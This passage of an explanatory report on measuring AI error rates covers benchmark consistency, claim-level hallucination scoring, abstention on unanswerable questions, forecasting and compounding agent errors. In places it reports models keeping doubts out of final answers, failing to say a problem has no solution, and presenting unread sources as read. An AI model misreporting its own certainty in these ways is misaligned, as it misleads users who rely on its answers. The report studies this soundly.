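| pass^4 | C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4) | Chance that all four attempts are correct |
| family pass^4 | The four prompts' pass^4 values multiplied together | Chance that all 16 attempts across a family are correct |

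Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly in five of six attempts. Its pass@1 is 83%. Any four of those attempts include at least three correct ones, so pass@4 is 100%. Only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four exclude the failed attempt, so pass^4 is 33%. If the model answers the other three prompts in the family correctly every time, family pass^4 is also 33%, even though 23 of its 24 attempts were correct.

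The top five models reached 96% to 98% on single attempts but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. Claude Fable 5.2, which led on recall, came ninth.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
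| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |

Part of this drop is arithmetic. If a model had an independent 97.8% chance of success on every attempt, it would get 16 in a row right only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra does much better than that because its failures are concentrated in a few prompts that it gets wrong almost every time. It gets nearly all the others right every time, so its pass@4 is barely above its pass@1.

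Other models are less consistent. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model failed six times out of six, and about half from prompts that it sometimes got right. Running each prompt once will catch every consistent failure but can easily miss an intermittent one. Retrying may fix an intermittent failure if someone can tell which answer is right.

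AA-Omniscience uses a single run. Jackson and colleagues justify this by showing that a sample of models got almost the same total score in each of ten repeats. But a model can get almost the same total while answering different questions correctly each time, because new errors can cancel out new successes.

Kelly and colleagues count refusals and cut-off replies as failures because they see no good reason for a model to refuse such harmless tasks. Counting them as correct would raise Fable 5.2 from 73.7% to 76.9% and move it up one place in the ranking. The benchmark has no human result for family pass^4, since each person tried an original once and nobody tried the variants, so it can't show whether people would be more consistent than the models.

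### Working an answer out and reading it off an image

Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 classify the wrong answers by cause, and it attributed 73% of them to visual perception. Misjudging a position, direction or path in an image accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting objects for 23%. Models classify errors imperfectly, especially when some of the errors are their own, but Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the classification and got a similar figure of 72%.

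The figures imply that the models gave wrong answers to prompts with images about twice as often as to those without. Even if the error rates were equal, we would expect a large share of visual errors, because 58% of the prompts include an image.

Extra reasoning helps much more on some tasks than on others. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from high to low, its family pass^4 fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks. Across all 18 models, higher effort added 28.5 points on tasks with strict formatting rules and 1.9 points on counting objects. A model can detect a spelling mistake by writing the word out letter by letter, but if it misreads a picture, it will presumably keep reasoning from the wrong count. There is less evidence on recall. Fable 5.2's accuracy on AA-Omniscience rises only from 77% to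 79% between its high and maximum settings, but results at low effort would be more informative.

People and models do worst on different types of questions. People scored lowest on mathematical and reasoning questions (76% and 77%) and highest on visual ones (84%), whereas the models scored highest on mathematical questions (98%) and lowest on visual ones (83%). The human and model scores cover somewhat different sets of questions, so only the order is comparable. Because the order differs, people can't judge how likely a model is to err by how hard they find a question.

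In 40% of the cases where a model failed a prompt, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. In another 8%, the model solved a famous version of a puzzle instead of the altered one in the prompt, or accepted a false premise. Text procedures, such as editing a string, produced 132 failures, mostly from the smallest models. In 42 of these failures, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

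Most of the wrong answers expressed no doubt. Fable 5.2 found some doubt in 19% of them, and Carbon found it in 13%. By Fable 5.2's labels, the share was 39% for Anthropic's models, 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Nobody labeled the correct answers for doubt, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's models hedge more specifically when they are wrong or hedge more in general.

Users will probably notice a smaller share of recall errors than of errors in elementary tasks. Anyone with the picture can spot a wrong count of mugs in seconds, but checking which county an old court case concerned requires finding the judgment.

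### Why these rates don't estimate everyday error

The choice of question can greatly change an error rate. In one of DeepMind's question families, which had four variants of a spatial reasoning task, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models failed that variant in 78 of 108 attempts (72%) and the other three in 11 of 324 (about 3%). Reviewers had checked that all four variants posed the same task and had clear answers.

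Both benchmarks favor questions that are hard for models. Kelly and colleagues kept an original only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, and they applied a similar rule to the variants with a panel of seven models. When they later cut each family from five prompts to four, they usually dropped a faulty variant or the one that models passed most often. Jackson and colleagues made their questions difficult from the start, and Artificial Analysis removed more of the easy ones for version 1.1.

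Suppose a company's staff ask a model 10,000 questions in a month and it gets 200 wrong, an error rate of 2%. An evaluator turns these questions into a benchmark but removes 9,000 that the model always gets right. The same model now gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, an error rate of 20%. To recover the 2% rate, a reader would need to know how many questions the evaluator removed, and neither benchmark's paper gives that number.

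Selecting questions this way makes sense because a test can't be used to rank leading models if they all get 99% of it right, and because researchers need examples of failures to study them. Kelly and colleagues state that their prompts expose blind spots and are not a uniform sample of everyday queries.

Selection can also distort comparisons between models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 84.5% and 71.3% on single attempts, were on the panel that helped choose DeepMind's prompts. The 18 newer models were not on the panel. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2%, about 20 points above Opus 4.8, but some prompts qualified because Opus 4.8 had failed them. The improvement would probably be smaller on prompts chosen without regard to either model.

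These benchmarks very likely overstate how often models err in ordinary use on questions of the same general kind, such as short factual queries or simple tasks with pictures. They don't set an upper limit on everyday error in general, because people also ask for long explanations, advice and predictions, and short questions with known answers can't measure the errors in those.

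## Long answers checked claim by claim

A request to explain how vaccines work has many good answers, so evaluators can't write down a single correct one before the test. They usually split each response into individual claims, look for evidence on each, and count the claims that the evidence doesn't support. Error rates measured this way vary widely. *HalluHard* cites a rate of about 1% for GPT-5 models on LongFact, a benchmark from 2024. In the paper's own test, 87% of the claims that GPT-5's reasoning version made in answer to research questions failed the check.

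### Splitting a response into claims

An early version of the method, *FActScore* (2023), breaks a response into atomic facts. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, describes these as short statements that each carry one piece of information. For example, the sentence "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes, both in physics" contains four atomic facts: the place of birth, the year of birth, the number of prizes and their field. Only the field is wrong, because Curie's second prize was in chemistry, so the sentence scores 75%. A grader marking the sentence as a whole would have to call it wrong or use a vague label such as "partly supported".

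For a response *y*, the score is

*f*(*y*) = (atomic facts in *y* that the reference source supports) / (all atomic facts in *y*)

The model's overall score is the average of *f*(*y*) over the prompts it responds to, so a response with five facts counts as much as one with fifty.

The score depends on how finely the program splits the text. If the program treated "born in Warsaw in 1867" as one fact, the sentence about Curie would have one error in three facts instead of one in four, and its error rate would rise from 25% to 33%.

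*OpenFActScore* lists three assumptions behind the method: there is no debate about whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the pieces of information in the source don't conflict or overlap. Equal weighting is hard to defend in medicine, where a wrong dose lowers the score only as much as a wrong approval date for the drug.

The score also measures whether the source supports a claim rather than whether the claim is true, so a response that correctly names Curie's daughters loses points if the source leaves them out. LongFact reduces this problem because its checking program, SAFE, searches the web for evidence on each claim instead of relying on a fixed collection of text.

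### Why precision rewards short answers

A response's precision is the share of its stated facts that are correct. Suppose one model writes a biography with 40 facts, 36 of them correct, and another writes one with five famous facts, all correct. The short biography has a precision of 100% and the long one 90%, although the long one gives the reader 31 more correct facts. A model can also raise its score by declining hard prompts, since the average leaves out the prompts it declines. *FActScore* acknowledges both problems and leaves recall to future work.

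Recall is the fraction of the facts belonging in a good answer that the response includes. It is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of those facts. An evaluator can instead set a target, say 20 correct facts, which would give the short biography a recall of 25% and the long one 100%. But any target is somewhat arbitrary, and a user who wanted a two-line answer would choose a lower one.

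### How HalluHard tests and marks a conversation

*HalluHard*, published in February 2026, has 950 opening questions, with 250 each about legal cases, research, and medical guidelines, and 200 about coding. After each of the tested model's first two replies, another language model plays the user and writes a follow-up question based on the conversation so far, so each conversation contains three replies. Two models tested on the same opening question may therefore get different follow-ups.

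The tested model must cite its sources in the text. In law, every sentence that relies on an outside source must end with a citation, and the model should give the exact page or paragraph.

For the three domains other than coding, a program extracts the claims that the response backs with a citation and picks five of them at random. The grader, a smaller GPT-5 model with web search, then checks two things about each claim:

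- whether the cited source exists and matches the details in the citation
- whether the source supports the claim, which the grader checks against the full text where it can, including PDFs

A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either check. *HalluHard*'s website gives the example of a claim that SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, covers diverse topics and time-sensitive knowledge. The claim cites the right paper with the right details, but that paper says reference answers should not change over time, so the whole claim fails.

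The grader must fail a legal claim if it cites a real case with the wrong year or if the citation could refer to more than one case. The grader must not correct a typo, even if it can tell which case the model meant. If a claim has several parts, the source has to support all of them. Statements in which the model says it is unsure or needs to check do not count as hallucinations.

The program extracts only claims with a citation attached, so the grader never checks a false statement without one, and the error rate doesn't count it. The instruction to cite everything should keep such statements rare, but a model that didn't follow it could get a misleadingly low error rate.

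Sampling a fixed number of claims from each response stops long responses from dominating the total. *HalluHard* argues that it also makes up for the lack of a recall measure, but models still have an incentive to say little. A random sample of five claims has, on average, the same error rate as the response it comes from, so a model that makes only a few safe claims will still do well.

To save money, the researchers ran only 100 of the 250 opening questions in each of these three domains. That gives up to 1,500 claims per domain for each model. They ran all 200 coding questions, which gives 600 responses.

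### Results in four domains

The table shows five of the 17 setups, all of which use models released between August and December 2025. Each figure is an average over the three replies, although rates changed as the conversations went on.

| Model | Research (% of claims) | Medicine (% of claims) | Law (% of claims) | Coding (% of responses) | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 87.3 | 83.8 | 46.9 | 41.2 | 64.8 |
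| GPT-5.2-thinking | 75.3 | 74.0 | 33.5 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 52.6 | 48.8 | 35.6 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 44.8 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 29.6 | 29.2 | 33.0 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Without search, every model had a much lower error rate in law than in research or medicine. One possible reason is that textbooks and later judgments repeat what a leading case decided, while the details of a research paper may appear only in that paper. The questions in the three domains may also differ in difficulty.

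The coding column counts whole responses instead of claims. The grader flags a response if it contains any invented installation step, import or function call. It doesn't check for other bugs, so a program that runs but adds up the wrong column would pass.

With search, Opus 4.5 has similar failure rates in medicine (29.2%) and coding (29.0%), but the medical rate is per claim and the coding rate is per response, so they don't show that it is equally reliable in both. If each coding response contains ten imports and function calls, and errors are independent, a response-level rate of 29.0% would mean that only about 3% of those items are invented. Under the same assumption of independence, a medical response with five claims would have an 82% chance of containing at least one failure. Errors tend to cluster, so the real difference is probably smaller.

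The published average combines the two units, which can change the ranking. GPT-5 without reasoning averages 71.8%, five points better than DeepSeek-Reasoner's 76.8%. On the three domains counted by claim, GPT-5 averages 78.9% and DeepSeek-Reasoner 77.5%, so GPT-5's overall lead comes entirely from coding. Including coding also narrows the gap between the two models with search. Opus 4.5 leads GPT-5.2-thinking by 8 points overall, but by 15 points without coding.

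### Whether web search helps

*HalluHard* tested search with two models. In research and medicine, search cut Opus 4.5's error rates by more than 50 percentage points and GPT-5.2-thinking's by more than 20. In each of the other two domains, it helped only one model. In law, Opus 4.5 improved by about 12 points while GPT-5.2-thinking got 2 points worse. In coding, GPT-5.2-thinking halved its error rate while Opus 4.5 got 3 points worse.

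The increases for GPT-5.2-thinking in law and Opus 4.5 in coding are too small to be good evidence that search does harm. The researchers also ran GLM-4.7, an open model, at three settings of temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. Its average rate barely moved, but its rate in law ranged from 64.6% to 69.4% and its rate in coding from 57.5% to 60.3%, with no consistent direction. Changes of 2 or 3 points in a single domain could therefore be chance.

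The summary on *HalluHard*'s website gives a rate of about 30% for the strongest setups, naming both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with search. That fits the paper's result for Opus 4.5, but the paper's average for GPT-5.2-thinking is higher, at 38.2%.

For GPT-5.2 in law, the amount of reasoning mattered more than search. Without search, its error rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. The high-effort rate is about 10 points lower than the model's rate with search at its default medium effort. Extra reasoning doesn't help every model, though, since Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every effort level.

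*HalluHard* suggests that stronger reasoning also carries a risk, because it leads to longer answers with more claims and references. GPT-5.2's legal answers cited 647 different sources without reasoning and 920 at high reasoning effort. But extra claims raise the claim-level error rate only if they are more likely to be wrong than the others, and GPT-5.2 had its lowest error rate when it cited the most sources.

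### Real sources with the wrong contents

A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist or the details are wrong, or because a real source doesn't contain what the model attributes to it. For the research questions, *HalluHard* reports the two kinds of failure separately. A claim can fail in both ways, so the figures overlap. The last column of the table shows all failures minus the first kind. Assuming the published rates share a denominator, these are the claims that cite a real source correctly but misstate what it says.

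| Model | Faulty citation | Content not supported | Either failure | Correct citation, misstated source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% | 22.6% |

Search removed most of the faulty citations from both models. It halved the share of claims in which Opus 4.5 misstated a real source but hardly changed that share for GPT-5.2-thinking, partly because GPT-5.2-thinking cited more real sources with search and so had more opportunities to misstate one. Among correctly cited claims, the failure rate fell from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 74% to 24% for Opus 4.5.

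The researchers think the models' choice of sources explains much of this difference. Claude cited more encyclopedic pages, while GPT more often found research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. The grader could read PDFs, so it sometimes judged GPT-5.2-thinking against a text the model had never seen. If this explanation is right, Opus 4.5's advantage may come more from citing pages it could read than from reading them more carefully. Either way, a model shouldn't present details from a paper it couldn't open as if it had read them.

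Even without search, the models misstated sources more often than they got the citation wrong. The researchers suggest that the training data explains this, since paper titles appear on many web pages but a paper's fine details usually appear only in its full text. This fits the earlier evidence that models make more errors on facts that rarely appear in their training data.

Search also makes the remaining errors harder to notice. A reader who checked that every reference exists and has the right details, but didn't read the sources, would catch 37% of GPT-5.2-thinking's failed claims when the model answers without search. With search, the reader would catch only 12%, because most of the failures then involve a real paper that says something else. For Opus 4.5, the share drops from 46% to 24%. Both models make fewer errors with search, but readers who see a working link have less reason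 to look for them.

### Why one test finds 1% and another 87%

GPT-5 models were tested on both LongFact and HalluHard, so a difference between model families can't explain the gap between the two. The topics explain some of it. LongFact mostly asks for long descriptions of subjects that the web covers well, whereas HalluHard asks for particular rulings, papers and guidelines. Models often guess about such obscure items, as the experiment with little-known artworks suggested.

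The demand for citations probably matters a great deal too. Suppose a model correctly writes that aspirin lowers the risk of a second heart attack, but cites a guideline that discusses only strokes. The claim would pass on LongFact because a web search quickly finds support for it. It would fail on HalluHard because the guideline doesn't support it, and anyone who relied on the citation would be misled.

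Strict marking raises the rate further. HalluHard counts a claim with three correct details and one unsupported one as a failure, while a method based on atomic facts would record three successes and one error. If every claim had four details and each independently had a 10% chance of lacking support, 34% of the claims would fail. The grader's mistakes could also move the rate in either direction.

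The 87% is therefore the share of GPT-5-thinking's cited claims that have a faulty citation or lack full support from the source, not the share of its statements about research that are false. This figure is more relevant to a researcher who plans to copy the claims and references into a paper. Someone who wants an overview of a familiar subject will probably see an error rate much closer to LongFact's. To find out how much each cause contributes, an evaluator would have to mark the same responses under both sets of rules.

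Even one company's figure for one model can change quickly. OpenAI's 2026 launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, according to archived copies of the page described in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). About two hours after the last copy with that figure, the page gave 2%. The same revision lowered the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of how the available models perform. The revision also made Astra's improvement over Sol look larger, since Astra's rate went from about a third of Sol's to about a fifth.

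## Questions with no settled or no available answer

Checking a response claim by claim works only if evidence exists for or against each claim. Some questions have no answer that anyone could check. The table gives an example for each of four reasons why this happens.

| Reason | Example | A confident error |
|---|---|---|
| The question rests on a false premise | "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" | "Yes, faster than most birds." |
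| The question lacks needed information | A vet prescribes a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram. How much should the owner give her? | "Give her 50 mg." |
| Nobody knows the answer yet | On 1 July 2026: will the first estimate of UK growth for the second quarter exceed 0.6%? | "Yes, it will." |
| Informed people disagree | Does an adult woman need a guardian's consent to marry under Islamic law? | "Yes, all the schools of law agree." |

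When a question has a false premise or leaves out a necessary fact, there is still one right kind of reply, and a grader can check whether the model gave it. The model should say that leopards have no wings if a question assumes they do, or ask what the dog weighs if the answer depends on it.

The forecast and the legal question are harder to mark because a definite answer may not be wrong. Growth might well exceed 0.6%, and three of the four main Sunni schools do require a guardian's consent. The confident error is to claim certainty about the forecast or consensus on the law. An answer that growth "will" exceed 0.6% overstates what anyone could know on 1 July, even if the figure turns out to be 0.7%.

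These problems lie in the question, so every model faces them. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that a particular model's own limits may also prevent it from answering a question that has none of these problems.

### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. The leopard and the dog are two of its examples. Its unanswerable questions cover all four cases in the table, plus questions about recent events whose answers may have changed since the model was trained.

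One benchmark includes unanswerable questions made by removing necessary information from existing math and science problems. It keeps the original problem, such as "A baker makes 12 trays of 8 rolls and sells 70. How many rolls are left?", and adds a copy that contains only "How many rolls are left?" A model should answer the original but not the copy, which lacks the numbers needed.

Kirichenko and colleagues count a reply as an abstention if it declines to answer, asks for details, corrects the premise or gives a clear caveat. Their main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Recall ignores answerable questions, so a model that declined every question would score 100%, but the models they tested rarely abstained without good reason. A small Llama model graded the replies and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample.

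Abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, was nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknowable answers and close to zero on medical questions with the patient's details removed. Model size made almost no difference, with the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter Llama models abstaining about equally often.

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they did worse even in math and science, the subjects that such training concentrates on. When one of them, s1.1, was allowed to reason at greater length, it got more answers right but abstained no more often on one set of math problems and less often on another. The models often expressed doubts in their reasoning that they left out of the final answer.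 *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models can represent internally that a problem has no solution and still fail to say so.

Snapshots of an open model, Tülu 3, from successive stages of its training suggest why abstention can fall. Abstention mostly rose while the model learned from example replies and from preferences between replies, but it fell after a stage that rewarded answers a program could verify. A program can verify an answer only if there is one, so this stage presumably gave the model little practice at recognizing questions that have none.

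The finding is limited because both reasoning models were open models that are now old, and changing the effort setting of OpenAI's o1 had mixed effects. A standing instruction describing when to abstain raised abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a different training reward can increase abstention, so the drop in abstention probably depends on what the training rewards and isn't inherent to reasoning.

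### False premises and nonsense in newer models

Peter Gostev's *BullshitBench v2* (2026) has 100 nonsense questions in software, finance, law, medicine and physics. The questions use real terminology, and some are about frameworks that sound plausible but don't exist. Three models grade each reply as clear pushback, a partial challenge or accepted nonsense.

Arena, a site that ranks AI models, published results in which the rate of clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91% across 88 combinations of model and reasoning level. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro both reached 48%. More reasoning didn't reliably raise the rate, and it lowered the rate for several model families.

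Failure rates depend heavily on how partial challenges are counted. Gostev later added the chat version of GPT-5.5, which clearly rejected 34 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. Its failure rate is 66% if a partial challenge counts as a failure and 27% if it doesn't. *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique* found that about 6% of "accepted" replies explicitly flag the problem. The graders agree with one another about 80% of the time, and one of them is Claude Sonnet 4.6, the top-scoring model.

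If a test contains only nonsense questions, a model that objects to everything gets full marks. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) therefore includes sound questions in its test of a small model that runs on the user's own device. The model invented an answer to 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises but wrongly declined only 0.7% of 150 sound ones, so general caution can't explain why it declined or corrected the other 30.9% of the false-premise questions. Making a model more suspicious can also do harm. According to *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), a model that checks a question's assumptions poorly gets worse at ordinary question answering.

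Results also vary by field. *Quantum-Audit* (2026) tests models on quantum computing. GPT-5.2 Pro correctly answered 81.4% of its 350 open-ended questions but only 64.9% of its 350 questions with false premises. One such question assumes that a well-known quantum algorithm solves a far wider class of problems than it does. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 79.7% to 65.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 64.4% to 56.3%. In *IslamicLegalBench* (2026), however, Gemini 2.5 Pro challenged 92% of the false premises. That test has only 51 such questions, but the difference between Gemini's two false-premise scores is too large to be due to chance. On the same test, GPT-5 and Grok 4 accepted 18% to 25% of the premises, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, accepted 86%.

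Newer models have improved on some of these tests. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, states that the model rejected false premises 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

False premises in real users' questions may be harder to detect than those written for a test. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of the questions in this collection rest on a false assumption. The study tested whether five models' confidence in their answers could distinguish 500 of these from 500 sound questions. The models' AUROC, the chance of ranking a random pair of one flawed and one sound question correctly, was between 0.49 and 0.58, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In an older dataset, the two kinds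 of question were almost perfectly separable, with AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99, but they also differed in vocabulary and genre, and the study attributes most of that success to the dataset.

### Forecasts and the Brier score

When nobody knows the answer yet, a good reply gives a probability. A single event can't show that a forecast of 80% was wrong, but evaluators can score a large set of forecasts once the outcomes are known. The usual measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

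Suppose a model gives each of ten events a 90% chance, and six of them happen. Each of the six adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each of the other four adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 3.30, so the Brier score is 0.33. If the model had given each event a 60% chance, it would have scored 0.24. Giving every event a 50% chance scores 0.25 whatever happens, so the overconfident forecasts scored worse than forecasts that carry no information.

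*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight models on 287 yes-or-no questions set on 1 July 2026, including the one about UK growth. The models could search, but only for material published before that date. The Brier scores calculated from the results are about 0.17 for GPT-6 Astra and about 0.18 for Claude Opus 5.5.

The two models' calibration differed much more. Wang and colleagues grouped the forecasts by stated probability and compared each group's average forecast with the share of events that happened. The average gap was 5.8 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 11.0 for Opus 5.5. Someone who only wants to know which events are more likely could use either model, but an insurer who sets prices from the probabilities would do better with GPT-6 Astra.

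On about a quarter of the questions, the models' average score was worse than 0.25 both with and without search. Some of these poor scores are unavoidable, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 70% will score 0.49 on the 30% of such questions where the event doesn't happen. Others reflect a weakness in the models. For example, published forecasts all overestimated one film's opening weekend, and the models that searched found this consensus and followed it.

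Language models have improved quickly at forecasting. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reported a Brier score of 0.227 for Claude Opus 4.5 on prediction-market questions. It puts superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, at 0.15 to 0.20 on similar questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024.

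A live contest supports the institute, though. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. These contests use conventional forecasting questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that researchers still need to find out how well the systems do on other types, such as questions about how an election result would change the odds of a stock market crash.

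A model that forecasts world events well may still forecast its own success poorly. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chances of resolving open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its average estimate was 62%, but it resolved only 9 of 87. Its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.351, whereas an estimate of 10% for every conjecture would have scored about 0.09. Still, a conjecture it resolved had a higher estimate than one it didn't about 71% of the time, so a mathematician could use the estimates to decide which conjecture to try first, but shouldn't read them as probabilities.

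### Questions on which informed people disagree

There is much less evidence on contested questions. AbstentionBench includes moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, and accepts a reply that says there is no single objective answer or sets out several views. Qwen 2.5 32B, one of the two best models on average, performed unevenly on subjective questions.

This way of marking treats any unqualified answer as a failure, even a well-argued one. The opposite error also matters, such as saying that scientists disagree about whether smoking causes cancer. Some of the moral dilemmas have a generally accepted choice and could expose a model that hedges on everything, but the recall calculation excludes them.

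A claim of consensus is easier to check than an opinion. Whether Islamic law *ought* to require a guardian's consent has no agreed answer to grade against, but a grader can refute the claim that "all the schools agree" with a reference book. Graders could look for such claims in replies to contested questions, provided that someone has recorded what the experts think.

### Does the lack of a settled answer cause more errors?

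We might expect models to make more confident errors on questions with no determinate answer. Training with verifiable answers gives a model no feedback on such questions, and Tülu 3's results suggest that this training can make the model more willing to answer them. The model also has less to check its reply against, since it can't test a view on inheritance tax the way it can test a solution to an equation, by substituting the numbers. Consistent with this expectation, all nine models listed in *Quantum-Audit* did worse on questions with false premises than on ordinary questions in the same field.

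There are also reasons to expect fewer errors on these questions. A request for a good novel about the sea has hundreds of acceptable answers, so it is hard to get wrong. Under the theorem on base models, the minimum error rate is also lower when more answers are acceptable. In AbstentionBench, leading models handled only one kind of question well, those with unknown answers.

High error rates on unanswerable questions can also be misleading. Suppose a model always gives an answer and knows 80% of the facts in a field. It will be wrong on 20% of the answerable questions and on 100% of those with a false premise. It behaves the same way on both, but its knowledge can help only when a question has a correct answer.

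Low error rates on open-ended questions are no more trustworthy, because readers may have missed the errors, as with the local history summaries described earlier.

To separate these explanations, an evaluator would need pairs of questions that differ only in whether they have a settled answer. "Which Sunni schools require a guardian's consent?" and "Is a guardian's consent required?" draw on the same facts, but only the first has a single correct answer. The questions would also need similar wording, because wording can affect the error rate. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested a small model, Minerva-7B, on 25 falsehoods, each presented in five ways. The model got 18 wrong when the question presupposed the falsehood, but only 3 in another framing.

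Experts would then check every claim in both sets of replies, including claims of certainty and consensus, while ordinary readers marked the errors they noticed in the same replies without help. If the experts found more confident errors on the unsettled questions, the lack of a settled answer would be a likely cause. If the experts found equal numbers but the readers noticed fewer on the unsettled questions, the low error rates that people report for such questions would be due to a lack of checking.

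## How errors accumulate over many steps

Most of the tests described so far involve a single reply from a model. An AI agent, a model that works through a task on its own with tools such as a web browser, may take hundreds of steps before anyone sees the result. A mistake at step 12 can make every later step that depends on it wrong.

The simplest model of such work assumes that a task has *n* steps, that each step succeeds with probability *p* whatever happened before, and that a single failure ruins the task. The chance that the whole task succeeds is then

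*p*^*n*

A model that is 99% accurate per step completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% accuracy per step, it completes the task about 90% of the time. The same calculation gives the error rate of a response with many claims.

Solving for *n* gives the longest task that a model can finish with a chosen success rate *s*:

*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Longest task at 50% success | Longest task at 99% success |
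|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 steps | None |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps | 100 steps |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a single-step score, but it makes the longest task a model can complete at a given success rate about ten times longer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that tests of short tasks can therefore make progress look slower than it is. They measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in one reply while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. By the formula, these results correspond to per-step accuracies of about 99.99% and 99.95%. An evaluator would need tens of thousands of single-step questions to tell the two models apart.

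### What the formula leaves out

Errors can cluster in some tasks. Suppose an agent carries out 100 tasks of 100 steps each and makes errors on 100 steps, or 1% of the total. If the errors fall at random, about 37 tasks contain none. If they all fall in ten tasks whose instructions the agent misread, 90 tasks contain none, although the accuracy per step is the same.

Some errors do no lasting harm. An agent looking for a software bug may open the wrong file, find nothing and move on to the right one. But if it converts a length to the wrong unit early in a calculation, every later result that depends on that length will be wrong.

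An agent may also notice a mistake and repair it. If it fixes nine out of ten errors before they do any damage, a 1% error rate per step has the same effect as a 0.1% rate, and success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, reports that when models try to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, they don't consistently improve it and sometimes make it worse. The survey also describes a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are especially hard to find through this kind of self-correction. If that is right, better models won't necessarily be better at repairing their mistakes. An error message from a program is more useful because it gives the agent information that it can't get by rereading its own work.

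The way an agent chooses its steps also affects whether it recovers from mistakes. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), agents that picked each step by how good it looked at the time rarely recovered from an early mistake. Agents that first explored where each option would lead recovered consistently, wherever the first mistake fell. These tests used fully predictable environments, though, and looking ahead is presumably harder on the open web.

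### Models that read their own mistakes

Before each reply, a chatbot normally processes the whole conversation so far, including its own errors. Sinha and colleagues tested whether those errors lead to more errors.

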